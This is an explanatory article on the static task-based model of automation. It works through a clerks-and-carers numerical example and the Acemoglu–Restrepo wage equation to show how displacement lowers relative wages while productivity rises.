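# How automating tasks lowers relative wages in displaced occupations while productivity rises: the static task-based model and its evidence

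## Tasks, occupations and competitive wages

Labour economists use the task-based model to study how wages change when machines take over tasks that people used to do. The model divides production into many separate tasks, each done by a worker or a machine. Much recent research on computers, industrial robots and generative AI builds on it.

In the model, the same automation can lower an occupation's pay relative to others and raise the economy's total output. This result follows from a few assumptions, which include neither a recession nor a monopolist holding wages down. How well it describes a real office or factory depends on how well those assumptions hold there.

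### Tasks and occupations

A task is a unit of work that goes into a final product and that either a worker or a machine can do. *Tasks At Work*, a survey of the task-based approach by Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), uses the smartphone as an example. Its tasks include designing the phone, making the chip, battery and camera, assembling the parts, checking the result, running the back office, and advertising, shipping and selling the phone. Craft workers, low-skilled workers, people working with computerised equipment, or robots could do the assembly.

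An occupation is a set of tasks that the same kind of worker does. Official statistics use a similar definition. Eurostat's *International standard classification of occupations (ISCO)* (2024) describes a system that groups jobs by their tasks and duties. O*NET OnLine, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, lists twenty tasks for general office clerks, who number about 2.6 million in the United States. The tasks include answering the telephone, sorting the mail, proofreading records, basic bookkeeping, running errands, training colleagues and troubleshooting the photocopier. Accounting software automates some of the bookkeeping but not the errands.

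A machine can do part of an occupation without doing all of it, and it need not work the way a person does. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) pointed out in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* that cash machines took over many of the functions of bank tellers, although the machines could not verify signatures or chat with customers.

Two occupations are enough to show how the model works. Clerks do paperwork, and carers look after old or ill people. Suppose a clerk can process 7 forms in an hour or help 1 patient to wash, while a carer can process 8 forms or help 4 patients. The carer is faster at both, but gives up 2 forms for each patient helped, while the clerk gives up 7. The clerk therefore has a comparative advantage in forms, meaning that the clerk gives up less care than the carer does for each form processed. In the model, workers are assigned to tasks by comparative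 advantage rather than speed. The simplest version assumes the extreme case, in which clerks can do only paperwork and carers can do only care.

A firm automates a task when a machine can do it for less than a worker, so displacement depends on wages as well as on technology. The labor cost of a unit of the task is the hourly wage divided by the number of units a worker completes in an hour. A clerk who earns $21 an hour, roughly the American median, and processes 7 forms an hour costs the firm $3 a form. If software can process a form for $2, the firm buys the software and saves a third of the cost, measured at the wage clerks earned before the software arrived. If clerks earned less than $14 an hour, the firm would keep them.

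Within a single task, the model treats workers and machines as perfect substitutes. Restrepo (2023), in *Automation*, defends this as a fair picture of narrow tasks, since a welding robot can in practice replace a human welder on a car body, but he accepts that it fits less well where customers prefer to deal with a person. Across tasks, substitution is imperfect. For example, a care home that washes fewer patients cannot make up for it by sending more invoices. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, λ, measures how readily production shifts towards tasks that have become cheaper. If λ is 0.5, a 10 percent fall in a task's relative price raises its relative quantity by only about 5 percent. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that λ is between 0 and 1.

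### Why pay equals what one more worker adds

The marginal product of a worker is the extra output a firm gets from employing one more worker, with everything else held fixed. In a hypothetical office, the first clerk adds $320 of output a day, the second $240, the third $170 and the fourth $110. Each clerk adds less than the one before because the office gets more paperwork done while the rest of the business stays the same size. If clerks cost $170 a day, the office hires three, because a fourth would lose it $60 a day.

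Competition brings the wage to that point. Suppose clerks earned $140 a day. An office with three would gain $30 a day from the third, and a rival with only two could offer that clerk $150 and still gain. Offices would keep bidding until the wage was close to $170. If clerks held out for more, offices would let the third one go. This requires many employers, none large enough to set the wage, and workers who can move freely between them. The simplest model lets workers change employers but not occupations.

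The three clerks together bring in $730 a day, or about $243 each, but each earns $170. The other $220 pays for the premises, the computers and the other staff. Pay depends on how much the last clerk adds, not on the average per clerk, and the two can move in opposite directions. When machines take over part of the paperwork, output per clerk may well rise, but the same number of clerks now share fewer tasks, so an additional clerk adds less than before.

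Total factor productivity (TFP) is the output an economy obtains from given amounts of labour and capital. It rises when software processes a form for $2 instead of $3, because the dollar saved can be used elsewhere. Sales per worker are a poorer measure of productivity. Restrepo notes that a rise in a firm's sales per worker relative to a competitor paying the same wages shows that the firm uses more capital or more skilled labour, which does not necessarily make it more productive.

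### Lower relative pay, lower real pay and lost jobs

Public argument about automation often confuses a fall in relative wages with a fall in real wages. Suppose clerks and carers both earn $20 an hour, and software then takes over some of the paperwork while prices stay the same. If clerks end up earning $21 and carers $25, the relative wage of clerks has fallen by 16 percent, although clerks can buy more than before. If clerks end up earning $18 and carers $22, the relative wage of clerks has fallen by about as much, and their real wage, which is what their pay can buy, has fallen too. The model's central argument shows that relative wages fall, but real wages can rise or fall depending on how much the machines reduce costs.

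In the simplest model, automation does not put anyone out of work, because each group offers a fixed amount of labor and wages adjust until firms want to employ all of it. A "displaced" clerk in this model has lost tasks but is still employed, at a different wage. Restrepo lets people offer less work when pay falls, so employment shrinks along with wages. Where law or custom stops wages from falling, more of the adjustment has to come through employment. France may be an example. Acemoglu and colleagues cite the economist Pierre Cahuc's argument that a high minimum wage and a rigid pay structure limited inequality there but widened the employment gap between more and less educated workers.

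### What "static" means

An equilibrium is a set of wages, prices and task assignments at which every worker has a job and no firm could cut its costs by giving a task to a different worker or machine. A static model compares the equilibrium before the machines arrive with the one after, and no time passes between them.

In the version of the model that Acemoglu and colleagues set out, firms make machines from the final good and use them up within the same period. Net output, the amount left for people to consume, is output minus the goods that went into machines. An economy that produces 100 and puts 15 into software has a net output of 85. Firms can always get more machines at the same cost per machine, so more automation does not drive up the price of machines.

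The model is static, so it leaves out saving, retraining and the transition from the old equilibrium to the new one, including how long it takes and who spends that time looking for work. Restrepo suggests reading the static economy as the steady state of one that accumulates capital over time at a constant interest rate. On that reading, the model describes a long run in which capital has fully adjusted but workers never change occupation, an assumption that fits a clerk aged 55 better than one aged 20.

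*Automation and Unemployment* (Nakamura and Zeira, 2018) uses a dynamic model in which firms must invest in machines one period ahead, and workers whose task a machine takes over spend a period searching before they start another job. In this model, unemployment due to automation tends towards zero over time, provided that firms adopt every new task and every new machine and that labour's share of income does not vanish. A static model can neither support nor contradict this result, because it does not include change over time.

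### Where the model came from

Nakamura and Zeira credit the first task-based model to David Champernowne, in 1961. The research that led to current work starts with Zeira's *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (1998), which examined differences between countries, not occupations. Zeira studied inventions that save labour but need more capital, and found that only highly productive countries adopt them, which widens the gap between those countries and the rest. Countries with low wages don't adopt them because, as in the example of the forms, the worker is cheaper than the machine.

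Autor and colleagues brought the idea to inequality. They called a task "routine" if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules, and they let output depend on routine labour L_R, computer capital C and nonroutine labour L_N:

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β, with β between 0 and 1

In the paper's model, routine labour and computers add together, so either can replace the other, while nonroutine work is a separate input that becomes more valuable as routine work gets cheaper. As the price of computers falls, pay for routine work falls with it, because no firm will pay a person more than the computer would cost. Workers may switch to nonroutine tasks if those pay better. If workers were instead bound to given tasks, according to the paper, the effects on the productivity of each task would be the same and only the switching would disappear. The static model of clerks and carers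 assumes that workers are bound to their tasks in this way.

"The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change" reported in 2003 that very few computer systems could draw inferences from models, solve novel problems or form persuasive arguments. AI systems now do all of these, so the line between routine and nonroutine work has moved a long way. The paper's reasoning does not depend on where that line is, only on machines being cheaper at some tasks and not at others.

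In their 2011 handbook chapter *Skills, Tasks and Technologies*, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor modeled three skill groups and a continuous range of tasks from simple to complex, with more skilled workers having a comparative advantage in more complex tasks. Their model distinguishes technology that makes workers better at their tasks from technology that takes over those tasks. In work published in 2018, Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo added new tasks for people to do, and they later allowed for many groups of workers with any pattern of comparative advantage.

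### What the older model could not explain

Before the task approach, most economists explained wage inequality as a race between education and technology. Technology raised the productivity of skilled workers faster than that of unskilled workers, schools and colleges raised the number of skilled workers, and the pay gap depended on which ran faster. As Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Unpacking Skill Bias*, write it:

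growth of (w_H / w_L) = −(1/σ) × growth of (H / L) + ((σ − 1)/σ) × growth of (A_H / A_L)

Here w_H and w_L are the wages of skilled and unskilled workers, H and L are their numbers, A_H and A_L are their productivity, and σ measures how easily firms can replace one kind with the other. In a well-known estimate, σ is about 1.4. With that value and steady growth in A_H / A_L, the equation tracks the pay premium of American college graduates fairly well.

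The equation also implies that real unskilled pay should rise when skilled workers become more productive, because the two groups make output together and an extra unskilled worker then adds more. In the United States, real unskilled pay fell notably over the four decades before 2020. The older model can attribute that fall to technology only if unskilled workers became less productive, which would mean that technology had regressed. The model also requires too much productivity growth. With σ at 1.4, the coefficient on the productivity term is about 0.29, so even a small rise in the premium takes a large rise in skilled productivity. Acemoglu and Restrepo calculate that if unskilled productivity had stayed constant, skilled productivity would have had to grow by 11.3 percent a year to explain the rise in the college premium from 1963 to 1987. That would have raised TFP by at least 1.9 percent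 a year, more than the actual growth of 1.2 percent.

Automation avoids this problem because it moves tasks from people to machines rather than making anyone better at a task. If machines cut the cost of an automated task by 30 percent, the figure Acemoglu and Restrepo use for industrial robots, the same rise in the premium requires TFP growth of as little as 0.54 percent a year. Automation could therefore account for the observed rise without implausibly high productivity growth. Testing whether it did requires data on which workers lost which tasks.

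### The argument in five premises

Stripped of its mathematics, the argument runs as follows.

1. Output needs many tasks, and one task is an imperfect substitute for another.
2. Each task goes to whichever worker or machine does it most cheaply.
3. Each worker's pay equals his or her marginal product.
4. Workers cannot leave their occupation.
5. Machines become able to do some of one occupation's tasks at a saving.

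Therefore the relative wage of that occupation falls, while productivity rises.

Productivity rises because firms automate tasks only when doing so is cheaper. The fall in the relative wage depends on more of the model's assumptions. If tasks were perfect substitutes, clerks could spend more hours on the remaining paperwork without lowering its value, and their pay would hold up. If clerks could become carers at no cost, some would switch until the two wages were equal again, spreading the loss across both groups. If a union contract or a dominant employer, for example, kept pay from following marginal product, the lower value of an extra clerk might not affect the wage at all.

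The word "some" in the last premise also matters, because Acemoglu and colleagues assume that every group keeps certain tasks that no machine or other group can do, so no occupation becomes redundant. Whether clerks also become poorer in absolute terms depends on how much automation saves. Restrepo expects real pay to fall where workers cannot move to other tasks and productivity gains are modest.

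## A two-occupation economy worked through in numbers

The example economy has 100 clerks and 100 carers, and neither group can do the other's work. It makes one product, the final good, which requires 100 equally important tasks. Clerks do 40 of them, carers do another 40, and machines do the last 20, which no person can do.

Each clerk makes one unit of a clerical task, each carer one unit of a care task, and each machine one unit of a machine task. Making a machine takes one unit of the final good. Wages and prices are measured in units of the final good, so the good has a price of 1.

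Acemoglu and colleagues call an economy of this kind the "no-ripples economy", because workers who lose tasks cannot compete for anyone else's.

### How tasks combine into output

Write y1 for the quantity of the first task, y2 for the second, and so on. Output, Y, is 100 times the geometric mean of the hundred quantities:

Y = 100 × (y1 × y2 × … × y100)^(1/100)

Output is 250 if firms do 2.5 units of every task, and zero if they leave any task undone.

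This formula is the case in which λ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, equals 1, the upper limit of the range that Acemoglu and colleagues assume. The advantage of choosing exactly 1 is that spending on each task becomes a fixed share of output. Doing 1 percent more of a single task raises output by a hundredth of 1 percent. Firms buy more of the task until the extra output only just covers the extra cost, which means that:

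0.01 × price × quantity = 0.0001 × Y

price × quantity = Y / 100

So firms spend 1 percent of output on each task, whatever its price. When a task becomes cheaper, they buy more of it, which keeps spending on it at 1 percent of output.

### From spending to wages

All the money that firms spend on clerical tasks goes to the clerks who do them. Clerks' total pay is therefore their task share times output, and dividing by the number of clerks gives the wage:

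wage = task share × Y / headcount

The same holds for carers. With 40 percent of the tasks and 100 people, each group earns 0.4 × Y / 100, or 0.004Y.

This equation alone does not fix the wage, because output is still unknown. The missing piece is that the cost of making the final good must equal its price of 1. Since firms spend Y/100 on each task, the quantity of a task with price p is Y/(100p). Putting that quantity into the formula for output gives:

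Y = 100 × [Y/(100 × p1) × Y/(100 × p2) × … × Y/(100 × p100)]^(1/100)

Y = Y / (p1 × p2 × … × p100)^(1/100)

(p1 × p2 × … × p100)^(1/100) = 1

The left side of the last line is the cost of making one unit of the final good. Competition keeps it at 1. If a unit cost 0.95 to make, firms would earn 0.05 on each one, try to make more, and bid up wages until the profit was gone.

A clerical task costs the clerk's wage, a care task costs the carer's wage, and a machine task costs 1. Grouping the hundred prices by who does the work turns the condition into:

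(clerk's wage)^0.4 × (carer's wage)^0.4 × 1^0.2 = 1

### The economy before automation

Both wages are 0.004Y, so:

(0.004Y)^0.4 × (0.004Y)^0.4 × 1^0.2 = 1

(0.004Y)^0.8 = 1

0.004Y = 1

Y = 250

Each clerk and each carer earns 0.004 × 250 = 1. Firms spend 20 percent of output, or 50 units, on machines, which leaves net output of 200. The 200 workers receive all of it.

The quantities are consistent with the prices. The 100 clerks work on 40 tasks, the 100 carers work on another 40, and the 50 machines do the remaining 20, which is 2.5 workers or machines per task in each case. With 2.5 units of every task, the formula gives an output of 250.

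### Software takes over ten clerical tasks

Suppose software becomes able to do 10 of the clerks' 40 tasks, such as running payroll and dispatching sales orders, which Restrepo mentions among the clerical work that software now handles. A unit of work costs 0.8 units of the final good when software does it and 1 when a clerk does, so a firm that switches saves 20 percent on the task. Clerks keep the other 30 tasks, which no machine can do.

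The clerks' task share falls from 40 to 30 percent, and the carers' stays at 40:

clerk's wage = 0.3 × Y / 100 = 0.003Y

carer's wage = 0.4 × Y / 100 = 0.004Y

Dividing the first by the second cancels Y:

clerk's wage / carer's wage = 0.003Y / 0.004Y = 0.75

The relative wage of clerks falls by exactly a quarter. The figure of 0.8 does not enter into it. As long as firms automate all ten tasks, the ratio is 0.75 whether the software saves a lot or a little. (When λ differs from 1, the ratio of task shares still sets the relative wage, but raised to a power.)

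The cost of the software does matter for what either group can buy. Write w for the carer's wage, so that the clerk's is 0.75w. The price condition now has four parts, for the 30 clerical tasks, the 40 care tasks, the 20 old machine tasks and the 10 newly automated ones:

(0.75w)^0.3 × w^0.4 × 1^0.2 × 0.8^0.1 = 1

0.75^0.3 × 0.8^0.1 × w^0.7 = 1

0.917 × 0.978 × w^0.7 = 1

w^0.7 = 1 / 0.897 = 1.115

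w = 1.115^(1/0.7) = 1.168

The carer earns 1.168 and the clerk earns 0.75 × 1.168 = 0.876. Since the carer's wage is 0.004Y, output is 1.168 / 0.004, or about 292.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 250 | 292.0 |
| Goods used up as machines | 50 | 87.6 |
| Net output | 200 | 204.4 |
| Total pay of the 100 clerks | 100 | 87.6 |
| Total pay of the 100 carers | 100 | 116.8 |
| Clerk's wage | 1 | 0.876 |
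| Carer's wage | 1 | 1.168 |

The same 200 workers produce 2.2 percent more net output, so productivity is higher. Carers can buy 16.8 percent more than before, while clerks can buy 12.4 percent less, so in this example clerks' real wage falls along with their relative wage.

Workers' share of output falls from 80 to 70 percent because machines now do 30 of every 100 tasks instead of 20. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), which models the private and public sectors separately, uses the same simplification, so labour's share of each sector's costs is 1 minus the share of tasks that machines do. The paper also works out the case where λ is not 1, in which this formula no longer holds.

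### Whether firms would go back to clerks

Firms chose the software when clerks earned 1, but clerks now earn 0.876. The solution is an equilibrium only if the software is still cheaper at the new wages. A unit of payroll work costs 0.8 with the software, so firms still save 8.7 percent by using it, down from 20 percent. A clerk could win one of the ten automated tasks by accepting less than 0.8, but has no reason to, since the other 30 tasks pay 0.876.

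Clerks cannot do care work, carers cannot do clerical work, and the new software can do only its ten tasks.

Acemoglu and colleagues avoid this check by assuming that the newly automated tasks are a very small part of the economy, so wages barely move and the machine stays cheaper. Here those tasks are ten percent of the total, too large a share for that assumption, and software that cost 0.95 would fail the check. It would be cheaper than a clerk who earned 1, but if firms automated all ten tasks, the clerk's wage would fall to about 0.85 and some firms would go back to using clerks. Firms would end up automating only about four of the ten tasks.

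### Why gross output rises so much more than net output

Output rises by 16.8 percent and net output by only 2.2 percent. Of the 42 extra units of output, 37.6 go into machines. The change can be split into three steps to show where this happens. (They are steps in the arithmetic only, not in time.)

1. Firms have software do the ten tasks in the same quantity as before. That takes 25 units of work, which used to occupy 25 clerks, at a cost of 25 × 0.8 = 20. Suppose for the moment that those 25 clerks sit idle. Output is still 250, but machines now use up 70 units of it instead of 50, so net output falls to 180.

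2. The 25 idle clerks go to work on the 30 tasks that clerks still do. Each of these tasks now has 3.33 clerks instead of 2.5, and output rises to 272.5. Machines still use up 70, so net output is 202.5.

3. Firms buy more machines of both kinds. With more clerical work being done, another unit of any machine task adds about 1.09 to output, while an old machine costs 1 and the software costs 0.8. Firms keep buying until an extra machine adds no more than it costs. Output rises to 292, machines use up 87.6, and net output is 204.4.

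The third step adds 19.4 units to output but only 1.8 to net output, because the machines that produce the extra goods use up nearly all of them. Gross output therefore overstates what people in this economy gain from automation. Because machines now take 30 percent of output instead of 20, gross output would have to rise to 200 / 0.7, or about 286, just to keep net output at 200.

The real gain comes from the first two steps. Replacing 25 clerks costs 20 units of goods, and those clerks produce 22.5 elsewhere.

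### Why an additional clerk is worth less

The 25 clerks who changed tasks each produced 1 before the software arrived, but in the second step above they add 22.5 in total, or 0.9 each. They add less because other clerks were already doing the work they moved into, not because they are slower or less careful. An office that no longer needs anyone to run the payroll can use the spare hours to proofread its letters twice, and the second proofreading catches fewer errors than the first.

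All clerks now earn the lower wage, including those who never worked on payroll. Firms spend 1 percent of output on each task, which is now 2.92 units. On each clerical task, 3.33 clerks split this and earn 0.876 each, while on each care task 2.5 carers split it and earn 1.168 each. Before automation, firms spent 2.5 units on each task and employed 2.5 workers on it, so workers in both occupations earned 1.

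The wage can also be checked directly against the marginal product, by adding a 101st clerk and leaving everything else as it is. Before automation, clerical work has a weight of 0.4 in output, so 1 percent more clerks multiplies output by 1.01^0.4:

250 × 1.01^0.4 = 251.0, a gain of 1.00

After automation, the weight is 0.3:

292 × 1.01^0.3 = 292.9, a gain of 0.87

Both gains match the wages, though the second is a little below 0.876 because adding a whole clerk slightly lowers the marginal product of clerks. Average output per clerk has risen from 2.5 to 2.92, while the marginal product has fallen.

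Two changes in the wage formula pull in opposite directions. The clerks' task share falls to three quarters of what it was, which is the displacement effect, and output rises by a factor of 1.168, which is the productivity effect:

0.75 × 1.168 = 0.876

Only the second factor applies to carers. They work no harder or better than before, and each care task still has 2.5 carers on it. But firms now have more of everything else to combine with care work and cannot find any more carers, so they bid up the pay of the existing ones.

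### The same technology without the displacement

Two variations on the example show that the clerks' loss comes from losing tasks, not from cheap machines as such.

In the first, software takes over no clerical work, but the machines that do the 20 old machine tasks become a fifth cheaper, falling from 1 to 0.8. Both groups keep their 40 tasks, so they still earn the same wage, w:

w^0.8 × 0.8^0.2 = 1

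w = 0.8^(−0.25) = 1.057

Clerks and carers each gain 5.7 percent.

In the second, clerks get a better tool that lets each of them do 25 percent more of every task they already do. A unit of clerical work then costs w/1.25:

(w/1.25)^0.4 × w^0.4 = 1

w^0.8 = 1.25^0.4

w = 1.25^0.5 = 1.118

Both wages again rise by 11.8 percent. Clerks gain no more than carers from the improvement in clerical work because its price falls in proportion to the rise in its output. With λ below 1, clerks would do worse than carers even with this tool. Acemoglu and colleagues find that in the no-ripples economy most of the benefit from a tool like this goes to the workers who did not receive it. A tool that augments clerks therefore may not raise their relative pay, but its effect on the pay gap is limited in a way that the effect of automation is not.

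Moving the ten tasks abroad would have the same effect as automating them. If a foreign office ran the payroll at 0.8 a unit, the equations would be identical, and the 29 units of the final good that firms spent on the new software would go to the foreign office instead. Acemoglu and colleagues make this point about smartphones, which robots could assemble in the United States or workers could assemble in Vietnam. For American workers the two are equivalent, provided that the country pays for the foreign work by exporting the final good. If it instead exported something made by clerks or carers in particular, demand for that group would rise and the numbers would change.

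## Why the displaced occupation's relative wage falls

When software took over ten of the clerks' forty tasks, their relative wage and their task share both fell by a quarter. The two fell by the same proportion only because λ was set to 1. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022), in *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality*, derive an equation for each group's wage in a more general model, with any number of worker groups and any value of λ. The equation also covers other kinds of technology, such as better tools for the same clerks, which affect relative pay quite differently.

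### Output, tasks and who does them

Write M for the number of tasks and y_x for the quantity of task x. Output is:

Y = [(1/M) × sum over all tasks of (M × y_x)^((λ−1)/λ)]^(λ/(λ−1))

Acemoglu and Restrepo use an integral over a continuous range of tasks, but a sum works the same way. The lower λ is, the more output depends on the scarcest tasks. The last exponent is undefined at λ = 1, but as λ approaches 1 the whole expression approaches M times the geometric mean of the quantities. This is the formula used so far, with M = 100.

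The quantity of each task depends on who works on it:

y_x = A_k × ψ_kx × (machines on task x) + the sum over all worker groups of A_g × ψ_gx × (workers of group g on task x)

Here ψ_gx is the number of units of task x that one worker in group g produces, or zero if the group cannot do the task. For the clerk who could process 7 forms or wash 1 patient in an hour, it is 7 for forms and 1 for washing. The A terms are multipliers that make a group, or all machines, more productive at every task.

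Each task goes to the workers or machines that can do it at the lowest cost. A unit of task x costs w_g / (A_g × ψ_gx) if a worker of group g makes it and 1 / (A_k × ψ_kx) if a machine does. Automation raises ψ_kx from zero to a level at which machines can do the task at a lower cost than the people who used to do it.

The task share of group g is:

Γ_g = (1/M) × sum over group g's tasks of ψ_gx^(λ−1)

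If every worker makes one unit of every task, an occupation's task share is the fraction of tasks it does, so clerks with 40 of the 100 tasks have a task share of 0.4. Otherwise, each task is weighted by how much work it provides. Suppose λ is 0.5 and clerks are four times as fast at one task as at the rest. That task is a quarter of the price, so firms buy twice as much of it. Making twice the quantity at four times the speed takes half as many clerks, so the task has a weight of 4^(−0.5), or one half.

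### The wage equation

The derivation in the *Supplement to "Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality"* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2022) has four steps.

1. Firms buy less of a task the more it costs. If p_x is its price, the quantity they want is y_x = (Y/M) × p_x^(−λ).
2. Competition brings the price of a task that group g does down to its labour cost, p_x = w_g / (A_g × ψ_gx).
3. Dividing the quantity by the number of units each worker makes gives the number of workers the task needs, (Y/M) × (A_g × ψ_gx)^(λ−1) × w_g^(−λ).
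4. Everyone in the group has a job, so the workers needed on all its tasks must add up to its headcount, L_g. This gives L_g = Y × A_g^(λ−1) × Γ_g × w_g^(−λ).

Solving the last line for the wage gives:

w_g = (Y / L_g)^(1/λ) × A_g^(1−1/λ) × Γ_g^(1/λ)

A group's wage depends on output per worker in the group, its workers' general skill at their tasks, and its task share. When λ = 1, general skill drops out and the wage equals the task share times output per worker, as in the worked example.

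To see what a small change does, take logarithms, which turn the products into sums. If automation is the only change, the headcount and A_g stay where they are, and what remains is:

change in ln w_g = (1/λ) × (change in ln Y − task loss of group g)

A group's task loss is the proportion of its task share that machines take over. A group that loses 1 of its 40 tasks has a task loss of 2.5 percent. With λ = 0.5, this loss pushes the group's wage down by about 5 percent (the displacement effect), while each 1 percent of extra output pushes it up by 2 percent (the productivity effect).

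### Why output drops out of the comparison

Growth in output enters every group's wage in the same way. Subtracting the carers' equation from the clerks' removes it:

change in ln (clerk's wage / carer's wage) = −(1/λ) × (clerks' task loss − carers' task loss)

The pay gap therefore depends only on the task losses, as it did with λ = 1, and automation widens it only if one group loses more tasks than the other. If clerks lost ten tasks to software and carers lost ten to lifting robots, the two wages would stay equal.

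For larger changes, if the two groups are the same size and equally productive, the exact wage ratio is the ratio of their task shares raised to the power 1/λ. When clerks keep 30 tasks and carers 40, clerks earn 0.87 times what carers earn if λ is 2, 0.75 times if λ is 1 and 0.56 times if λ is 0.5. So λ affects how far the relative wage falls, but not whether it falls. Each clerical task now has a third more clerks than each care task has carers, and firms will use the extra clerical work only if it becomes cheaper relative to care. The relative wage falls modestly if firms can switch easily between tasks, and steeply if they can't.

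The equation changes in two ways when the economy has many industries. First, a group's task loss becomes an average over industries, weighted by the share of its pay that the group earns in each. If clerks earn 60 percent of their pay in banks, which automate 20 percent of clerical work, and 40 percent in hospitals, which automate 5 percent, their task loss is 14 percent. Second, the equation gains a term for industries that grow or shrink as automation changes prices. This term does not cancel, because clerks and carers work in different industries. Acemoglu and Restrepo control for it when they estimate the equation with American data.

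### What the formula takes for granted

The equation for wage changes depends on a no-overlap assumption. First, no two groups of workers can do the same task, which rules out ripple effects, where displaced workers lower other groups' pay by competing for their tasks. Second, machines are cheap enough that firms use them for every task machines can do.

With λ = 1, software at 0.8 a unit stayed cheaper than clerks. If λ is lower, clerks' wages fall further, and clerks may then take back some of the tasks.

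### The clerks' economy with λ = 0.5

Acemoglu and Restrepo set λ at 0.5 for their main calculations, an estimate from Anders Humlum's research on robots in Denmark, and repeat them with 0.3 and 0.7. Before automation, λ does not affect the clerks' economy because every task costs 1. Clerks and carers earn 1 and output is 250.

If software at 0.8 a unit took over all ten tasks, the ratio of the two wages would be (0.3/0.4)² = 0.56. Carers would earn 1.29 and clerks 0.73. But no firm would pay 0.8 for software to run the payroll when a clerk would do it for 0.73. Some firms would hire clerks for the work again, bidding up their wage until it reached 0.8. At that wage software and clerks would cost firms the same, and each would do some of the ten tasks.

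All 40 of the original clerical tasks now cost 0.8 a unit, whoever does them. The carer's wage, w, follows from the condition that the final good costs 1 to make. With λ = 0.5 this means that the square roots of the hundred task prices must average 1:

0.4 × √0.8 + 0.4 × √w + 0.2 × √1 = 1

√w = (1 − 0.358 − 0.2) / 0.4 = 1.106

w = 1.222

The relative wage of clerks is 0.8 / 1.222, or about 0.65, well above the 0.56 that the formula gives. Solving the wage equation for their task share gives 0.4 × √0.65, or about 0.324, so software ends up with between seven and eight of the ten tasks.

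In this economy, the cost of the software affects the wage ratio more than λ does. Across the values of λ that Acemoglu and Restrepo try, the formula gives wage ratios from 0.38 (λ = 0.3) to 0.66 (λ = 0.7). The actual ratio, after some firms have gone back to clerks, stays at about 0.65 or 0.66. λ instead changes how much work the software keeps, from fewer than five tasks at λ = 0.3 to all ten at λ = 0.7.

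With λ = 0.5, the software would have to cost less than about 0.73 to keep all ten tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that automation saves 30 percent, which would put the cost at 0.7. Clerks would then earn 0.74, no firm would want them back on payroll, and the ratio would be 0.56, as in the formula. Software only slightly cheaper than clerks lowers their relative pay less than much cheaper software does, because firms give some of the tasks back to clerks. Once the software is cheap enough to keep all ten, further price cuts don't change the ratio.

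### Better tools for the same tasks

Automation is one of several ways technology can change a job. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, illustrate the differences with electricians. A robot that installs cable takes a task away from them, while an electric cable stripper leaves the task with them and helps them finish it faster. The stripper may raise electricians' pay, but the paper describes the effect as ambiguous because faster work also makes cabling cheaper.

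In the wage equation, a better tool raises the group's productivity, A_g, whose exponent is 1 − 1/λ. The exponent is zero when λ is 1 and negative when λ is below 1. When λ is 0.5, the exponent is −1, so a 25 percent rise in the group's productivity lowers its wage by a fifth if output is held fixed.

Suppose clerks get the same tool as before, which lets each of them do 25 percent more of everything. There is now 25 percent more clerical work for each unit of care work. Because tasks are poor substitutes, a care home has little use for the extra letters and invoices, and they will all sell only if the price of clerical work relative to care falls to 1/1.25², or 0.64. Each clerk produces 1.25 times as much and sells it at 0.64 times the price, so clerks earn 0.8 of a carer's wage. The wages themselves are 1.23 for carers and 0.99 for clerks. Clerks end up slightly poorer even though they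 produce more, and nearly all the benefit goes to carers, whose work is now the scarce part of production.

If λ were 2, the relative wage of clerks would instead rise by about 12 percent, because firms would use much more clerical work as it became cheaper. Economists who explain inequality by technology that favours skilled workers therefore need an elasticity above 1, whereas the argument about lost tasks holds whether it is above or below 1. A tool increases what each clerk produces, and λ determines whether the extra quantity outweighs the lower price. Automation doesn't increase what a clerk produces on the remaining tasks, so the only gain to offset the lower price is the general growth in output, which carers share.

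Automation and better tools also differ in how much they lower a group's relative pay for a given gain in productivity. Acemoglu and colleagues divide the direct effect on the group's relative pay by the accompanying productivity gain. Leaving out the factors that both technologies share, the ratio for a better tool is 1 − λ, which is 0.5 when λ is 0.5 and cannot exceed 1. For automation, the ratio is 1 divided by the cost saving, or 5 if machines save 20 percent and 20 if they save 5 percent. A better tool can therefore lower its users' relative pay only when it also makes the economy a good deal more productive, whereas so-so automation can do so for almost no productivity gain.

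### Better machines, new tasks and offshoring

The same equation covers three other changes. The table shows the effect of each one alone on the clerks' economy, with λ = 0.5. The labour share is the fraction of output paid to the 200 workers.

| Change | Clerk's wage | Carer's wage | Clerk's relative wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 80% |
| Software can do ten clerical tasks at 0.8 | 0.80 | 1.22 | 0.65 | 73% |
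| A foreign office can do the same ten tasks at 0.8 | 0.80 | 1.22 | 0.65 | 73% |
| Clerks get a tool that makes them 25% faster | 0.99 | 1.23 | 0.80 | 80% |
| The 20 old machine tasks become a fifth cheaper | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1 | 82% |
| Ten new clerical tasks appear | 1.22 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 82% |

Improving machines in tasks they already do, such as replacing a slow server with a faster one, raises all wages in the same proportion, as it did with λ = 1. When λ is below 1, it also raises the labour share, because firms buy only a little more machine work when its price falls and so spend a smaller share of output on it.

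The predicted effect on wages depends on whether a model treats a robot as a better machine or as a machine that takes over a person's task. A model with only two aggregate inputs, labour and capital, can represent a robot only as more productive capital, and Acemoglu and colleagues point out that this makes every wage rise by assumption. Economists can imitate automation in such a model by changing the weights on labour and capital by hand, but the model does not indicate which weights to change or by how much.

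In the model, better machines raise all wages, but this result applies only to machines that do a task alone. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson give a lighter, faster cable stripper as their example of better capital, and they call its effect on wages ambiguous. An electrician still does the work, so in the wage equation the new stripper counts as making the electrician faster, and the price of cabling can fall by more than the quantity rises.

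New tasks for workers do the reverse of automation. Acemoglu and colleagues mention radiology, which became a major occupation because of advances in radiography. For electricians the equivalent is the spread of ethernet, fibre-optic cable and lighting that responds to who is in the room, all of which need planning and maintenance that no electrician did before. According to a study that Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson cite, more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had an occupational specialty that did not exist in 1940. A new task adds to a group's task share, which Acemoglu and colleagues call the reinstatement effect:

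change in ln w_g = (1/λ) × (change in ln Y − change in ln M + group g's share of new tasks)

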